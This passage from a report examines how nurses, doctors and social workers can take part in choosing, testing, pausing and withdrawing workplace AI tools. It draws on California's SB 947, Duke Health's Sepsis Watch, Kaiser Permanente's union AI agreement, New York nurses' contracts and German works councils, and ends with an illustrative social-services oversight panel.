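Another new law, SB 947, bars employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or fire someone. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The law restricts discipline based on a machine's judgment, which is different from discipline for disagreeing with a machine. If the performance review draws on data from AI, as half the nurses in the Black Book poll said theirs did, the other evidence may not be very independent of AI.

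Without waiting for another bill, a hospital could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith, and take override counts out of performance reviews. It would still need to investigate overrides that harmed patients, as it would any other clinical decision. It should investigate just as closely when a nurse followed the tool and the patient was harmed, or staff will learn that it is safer for them to agree with the tool.

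## How can practitioners take part in choosing, testing and changing a tool?

A promise not to punish a nurse for overriding a tool protects her once the tool is on her ward. By then her hospital has chosen what the tool predicts, signed a contract and set the alert threshold, and she can only work around those choices one patient at a time. If she had taken part in those decisions, she might have prevented some of the errors she now has to catch.

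Practitioners can have very different amounts of power over a tool, depending on how they take part. Managers who consult them have to hear their views but can still decide as they like. Practitioners with votes share in the decision, though others may outvote them. Practitioners who can stop a tool can keep it out of use until somebody deals with their concern.

### Five points of entry

An employer could involve practitioners at five points in a tool's life. The last column of the table is a suggestion, because most employers decide for themselves how much power to share.

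| Point of entry | What practitioners contribute | What they need to see | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Which tasks go wrong, and what they would do with a prediction | The problem management wants to solve, the budget, and options without AI | Consulted |
| Purchase | Realistic cases to try on each product | Vendors' test results, prices, and contract terms on updates | Voting |
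| Testing before launch | Awkward cases, and a view of which errors are serious | The results, including errors for particular groups of people | Able to stop the launch |
| Changes during use | Reports of new kinds of error | Notice of each update, and checks on the new version | Voting |
| Withdrawal | Signs that the tool is doing harm | Incident reports, and the cost of working without the tool | Able to pause it, and voting on whether to end it |

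When an organisation is still defining the problem, nobody knows whether a tool would work, so a veto would rest on guesswork. Just before launch, practitioners can base a veto on test results, and stopping causes relatively little disruption because no one depends on the tool yet. Withdrawing a tool after launch is harder. A radiotherapy department whose staff have stopped planning by hand, for example, cannot easily switch off its planning software. Practitioners who want a real power to pause a tool therefore also need to keep up the old way of working.

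When buying a note-taking tool, MultiCare, a health system in Washington state, enrolled about 550 physicians and other senior clinicians in a comparison of three products, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy*. The share with at least one symptom of burnout was 60% before they used one and 16% afterwards. These are the health system's own figures, and clinicians who disliked the products may have stopped using them. The team also measured time spent in charts, after-hours work, productivity and billing codes, but the article mentions no count of errors in the notes. Clinicians could have counted errors by checking a few of their own notes from each product.

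### What British social workers wanted

Practitioners and managers may disagree about which problem needs solving. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 people in British social work, conducted in February and March 2023. Five were frontline staff, and the others worked in policy, senior management or universities. All 13 opposed using AI to support decisions about people's care and thought practitioners should help design new technology.

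One social worker suspected that software for big decisions solved "a problem that doesn't exist", because social workers already make those decisions with managers, police and health staff. The social worker found small everyday decisions harder, and an AI tool might help with these, for example by finding a counselling service that takes 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse and accepts referrals from the right borough. Using AI to find services was the most common proposal, suggested by six interviewees, but a council that asked only its managers might have bought a risk score instead.

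Interviewees disagreed about automatic transcription. Two thought it would help greatly, and one of them expected it to save hours every week. Two others feared it would make conversations with families worse. One said families sometimes mention something useful in casual chat and might do so less if software was noting every word. A single social worker on a project team could therefore not have spoken for all of them.

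They had also learned to distrust consultation. One interviewee whom developers had consulted said that "not much of it made it into the final product". Another had heard from members of the public who joined health service groups as experts by experience, but felt like tokens and saw nothing change. Lack of time, energy and knowledge of AI also discouraged people. Some interviewees wanted to train a small group of interested social workers to speak for the rest, and one suggested paying people for their time. Another described a project that disappointed everyone because each party had hoped for something different and hardly anyone had said what they wanted.

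Wassall and colleagues recruited participants through the British Association of Social Workers, including some whom its head of policy and research already knew. Four of the five frontline staff had little exposure to AI at work, and the interviews took place before dozens of councils began piloting AI note-taking. The study is therefore better evidence of why social workers distrust consultation than of which tools they would choose today.

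### Why staff resist tools that benefit others

Even a well-made tool can fail if its users gain little from it. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review, based on five years of observing 15 decision-support tools at Duke Health in North Carolina, describes one such case. Leaders of the intensive care unit at Duke's main hospital wanted to stop admitting patients with a type of heart attack that did not require intensive care. A team of cardiologists, data scientists and others spent a year building a tool to identify these patients. Emergency doctors had to enter the data, but most of the benefit went to the intensive care unit, and the tool had failed three weeks after its launch.

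If an emergency doctor sent such a patient to intensive care, senior managers and intensive care staff could see what the tool had recommended and whether the doctor had followed it. Besides the extra work, emergency doctors disliked the idea that people who had not seen the patient were trying to control the decision.

Duke's developers did better with a tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Cardiologists wanted low-risk patients to get treatment outside the hospital, and this time the developers asked the emergency staff what made that difficult. The staff said it was hard to prepare these patients for discharge quickly and ensure they would get follow-up care, so the team also worked on follow-up appointments. Hospital leaders also began measuring emergency staff on how well they identified such patients. This gave staff a reason to use the tool, but it might also make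 them reluctant to disagree with it.

For a tool that predicted chronic kidney disease, developers gave clinicians interactive charts showing how many patients with each score went on to develop the disease. The clinicians could then set the thresholds themselves without having to understand the model. Family doctors were already getting too many alerts, so Duke created a post for a clinician who monitored over 50,000 patients and read the medical record of anyone the tool flagged before contacting their doctor.

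The article concentrates on getting staff to accept tools. Acceptance matters because a tool can't help if nobody uses it, but practitioners also accept tools that mislead them. The article also advises developers to spare busy staff by asking other people to help test a tool. This may reduce practitioners' influence, and the other testers may have a different idea of which errors are serious.

### How nurses and doctors shaped Sepsis Watch

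Duke's Sepsis Watch model uses deep learning, so nobody can fully explain how it reaches a score, but emergency staff still influenced what it was used for. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, many of them objected while Duke was developing the tool because they wanted to keep making the final diagnosis and ordering tests and drugs themselves. The project team left those tasks to them and used the model to support other work.

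Sendak and colleagues described the resulting routine in 2020. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team monitored emergency patients' risk scores on a screen. When a patient's risk was high, the nurse read the chart and phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The team preferred a phone call to another automatic alert partly because clinicians were already ignoring many alerts. A call also let the doctor ask questions, though the nurse could not explain the score either.

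The calls created work for the nurses. *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 study of Sepsis Watch by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, found that nurses did a great deal to fit the tool into the hospital. They had to interrupt busy doctors in another department with warnings the doctors might not welcome, so they learned to check the chart for relevant details first, choose a good moment, and word the call tactfully. Others could easily overlook this effort, and a hospital that copied the software without giving nurses time for the calls might get much less from it.

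The emergency doctors had considerable power over the tool before the launch, since the team changed its role to meet their objections. After the launch, the nurses seem to have shaped it most, by working out how to use it. They did not need a vote to do this, but they had no guarantee that anyone would reduce their other duties.

Duke's team measured the model's accuracy for the label and also invited staff who had developed the hospital's older, rules-based sepsis tool to help design an experiment on the new model. This was sensible because people attached to the old tool had a reason to make the test demanding.

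However, if patients did better after the launch, the cause could be the model, the extra nurse or the telephone calls. The effect of involving staff in the design would be even harder to isolate, because Duke did not build a version without their input for comparison.

### Hospital committees

Staff at most hospitals depend on management to invite them to take part. Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser Permanente, HCA and Mayo Clinic shape AI investments and the design of tools. But "workers" can cover people with very different jobs. HCA says that clinical and nursing leaders led the design of the Timpani scheduling software, and leaders' involvement is weak evidence that ward nurses have a say.

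Nebraska Medicine has a less formal approach. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling AI’s workforce readiness gap*, its data scientists visit the wards to see which parts of the work cause trouble, then build tools with the clinicians who will use them. This probably suits people who would never apply to join a committee. But management can end the visits at any time, and clinicians who help refine a tool may have no power to reject it.

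### What Kaiser's unions asked for and what they got

A union contract can give staff rights that management cannot withdraw when it loses interest. In August 2025 Kaiser Permanente reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster spent more than 150 hours following the group that negotiated it, and describe the process in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Kochan had earlier presented both sides with a framework for involving workers, so he had some stake in the result. The table compares what the union representatives requested, according to that account, with the text of *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025).

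| What union representatives asked for | What both sides agreed |
|---|---|
| Involvement from the moment somebody defines a problem | A forum for "early engagement", and staff input at stages that "may include" defining the problem |
| A complete list of the AI tools in use | Discussion of current technology, and information about planned introductions |
| Seats on existing technology committees | A separate task force of five union and five management members |
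| Protection for staff whose judgment differs from the AI's | AI that complements their judgment, with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate" |
| Openness about AI in hiring, promotion and performance reviews | Notice to the union, following local practice, of new AI for monitoring productivity or performance |

Managers resisted, saying that they wanted to adopt tools quickly and that some purchases involve confidential information. One pointed out that ideas for new technology come from all parts of a large organisation, so a promise to involve staff "at inception" could produce endless disputes about when inception was. Managers also said that a full list of AI tools might not be feasible. That is plausible at a company whose regions buy software separately, but a nurse can hardly question a tool if her employer has no record that it uses AI.

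The task force covers projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, though its members may agree to look at other large ones. It can discuss plans and make recommendations, but the agreement gives it no power to stop a tool. Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which frontline staff and managers from one department meet regularly, can also propose uses for AI, but it is unclear how their proposals will reach the task force. Kochan and colleagues noticed that few of the managers who choose Kaiser's technology took part in the negotiations. They conclude that the agreement's opening statement of values does not set clear, enforceable limits.

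The AI terms survived a bitter pay dispute that included two strikes. In April 2026, *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026) told Kaiser's employees that union members had ratified 52 local contracts. The AI agreement is an addendum to each contract, including those covering nurses in Southern California.

Other Kaiser staff in California were still seeking protections against AI in their next contract. The Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* (2026) reported in February that therapists and other mental health workers had picketed and gone on hunger strike over this and other issues. They feared layoffs and harm to patients. Kaiser responded that AI does not replace human assessment and care.

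### What New York's nurses won

About 10,500 nurses at New York's Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals ratified new contracts in February 2026 after nearly a month on strike. Their union listed safeguards against AI among its gains (NYSNA, *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West*, 2026). Under the tentative deals, Montefiore's nurses could use their clinical judgment to override AI decisions about care, and Mount Sinai would notify the union before introducing technology that affected nursing (Armstrong & Getty, *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike*, 2026). Neither term gives nurses a vote on whether to introduce a tool.

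Accounts differ on whether the union also won protection for jobs. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the Montefiore and Mount Sinai deal had terms to prevent nurses from losing their jobs to AI. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a fierce critic of the union, wrote later that month that a new agreement let nurses depart from AI recommendations but did not stop AI from eliminating their jobs. (It may have been describing another hospital's contract.)

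Montefiore's layoffs show why the exact terms matter. According to Truthdig, a union representative told the twelve nurses in May that the hospital planned to eliminate their jobs. One nurse said the hospital had not given proper notice. The right to override a recommendation about a patient would not have helped them, because they were not contesting a recommendation.

Under their union contract, nurses at South Shore University Hospital on Long Island review AI before the hospital introduces it. NYSNA said in 2025 that this was the first nurses' union contract in the state to include such a review. Reviewing a tool is more useful than being notified of it, provided that nurses see test results and the hospital has to answer their objections. More hospitals are agreeing to terms on AI. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026)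 reported in November that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had won such terms in a new contract.

### German works councils

In Germany, staff get these rights from a national law, the Works Constitution Act, and don't have to strike for them. Employees can elect a works council, and an employer that plans to use AI must inform the council in good time and discuss the effects on staff with it. If the council needs to assess an AI system, the law presumes that it needs an expert, whom the employer normally pays.

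The council has more power over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce such technology, and if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. German courts have interpreted this rule broadly, so it can cover ordinary software that records who did what. A note-taking tool that logs how long each social worker spends on a draft would probably be covered.

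But the rule protects employees from surveillance, so it does not entitle a council to reject a tool for leaving clients' needs out of its summaries. A council that can delay the tool may still be able to bargain for better testing. The act also does not cover many nurses and social workers, because public employers have staff councils under separate laws and the churches, whose charities run many German hospitals and care services, have their own system.

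### Costs, conflicts and vetoes

Managers at Kaiser worried that busy union representatives would slow decisions about unfamiliar technology. The representatives replied that projects are delayed when staff are brought in too late. Duke's experience supports their point, since it spent a year on a heart attack tool that emergency doctors would not use. Participation still takes time away from clients. If five social workers each spend four hours a month on a panel, that takes 20 hours a month. The Swindon pilot's figures suggest that AI note-taking saves about that much time on eight assessments. A council that counts those savings when it buys the tool could use some of the saved time to check it.

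Involvement can also be token, as several of the British interviewees had found. More meetings may not help, since some managers at Kaiser privately told Kochan and colleagues that they saw little value in existing joint committees. An employer can make tokenism easier to detect by publishing each recommendation from practitioners with its decision and the reason for it. If practitioners changed none of the decisions published in a year, they have good grounds for giving up their seats.

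Practitioners' interests can conflict with those of the people they serve. A social worker may want to keep a note-taking tool because it gets her home on time, while a client suffers from what the summaries omit. A union may oppose software that threatens jobs even if it would make patients safer. Managers have conflicts too, since they are responsible for the budget. Clients therefore need to take part in these decisions themselves, and several of the British interviewees wanted families involved. Negotiating over jobs separately would also help, so that nobody has to present a fear of layoffs as a concern about accuracy.

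The most serious worry is that practitioners will block tools that would have helped. All 13 people whom Wassall and colleagues interviewed rejected AI support for decisions. Yet the child-protection trial *Better Together?* found fewer injuries among children whose teams could see a risk score. If social workers like those interviewees had held a veto when the agency first proposed the score, they might have blocked it before anyone could learn this. Letting practitioners stop the launch only after a test carries less risk, especially if they must give a reason that further evidence could address.

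Some objections do not depend on evidence of that kind. One interviewee said it can feel horrible to think that a machine is making decisions about you. A trial that found fewer injuries would not settle whether that feeling matters more than the reduction in injuries. Practitioners can raise the question, but elected politicians are better placed to answer it for the public.

These cases do not show whether participation leads to better outcomes for patients or clients. Duke's experience is mainly about whether staff use a tool, and Kaiser's agreement is too recent to judge. Several councils could test this together by introducing the same note-taking tool in all their offices and giving practitioners in a randomly chosen half of the offices the powers in the first table. After a year, they could compare the two groups of offices by how often the notes contained serious errors and how many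 clients complained.

### An illustrative panel for a social services agency

The arrangement below is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes an agency with 200 social workers who use an AI note-taking tool and a chatbot that answers questions about benefits.

The agency sets up a panel of nine voting members. Social workers elect five: two from children's services, two from adult services and one from the night team. Two members are people who have used the agency's services. The other two are a team manager and the head of IT. An analyst and a union representative attend without a vote. The union representative takes any question about jobs to the agency's ordinary negotiations.

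The seven social workers and service users each get four paid hours a month for one meeting, reading, and talking to colleagues or other clients. The agency reduces the social workers' caseloads to match. Every three months, two trained reviewers compare 60 randomly chosen summaries with the recordings. Each review takes about 40 hours. The group's time and the reviews together come to 496 hours a year, a little under a third of a full-time post.

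Members receive papers a week before each meeting. For a proposed tool, the papers are a page on the problem and the options that don't use AI, the vendor's test results, the name of the underlying model, the price, and the contract terms on updates. For a tool already in use, they are the latest sample, staff's error reports, a list of changes, and the number of overrides, with no staff named. Members keep prices confidential but may tell colleagues anything that affects how to use the tool.

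Management consults the panel before it decides that a problem needs AI. The panel then votes on which product to buy and on major changes, and no tool goes live unless a majority approves the test results. Once a tool is in use, any two of the elected social workers can pause it if one of these things happens:

- An error in its output contributes to serious harm to a client, or nearly does.
- At least three of the 60 sampled summaries contain an error that could change a decision about someone's safety or care.
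- Three social workers independently report the same kind of serious error within a month.
- The vendor changes the model without 30 days' notice.

If 10% of all summaries contained such errors, the sample would trigger a pause about 95% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, it would trigger one about 2% of the time. At 5%, the chance is 58%, so the panel should not treat one good sample as proof that the tool is safe.

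A named manager switches the tool off the same day for up to ten working days. The panel then votes on whether to restart it, restrict it or end the contract. The agency's director can overrule the vote but must send the reasons to all staff.

If a full pause means that each of the 200 social workers spends two and a half hours longer on each of two assessments in those ten days, the agency loses 1,000 hours, about twice what the panel uses in a year. Where it can, the panel should pause only the affected use, such as notes of meetings with interpreters. The vendor contract should also let the agency go back to the previous version.
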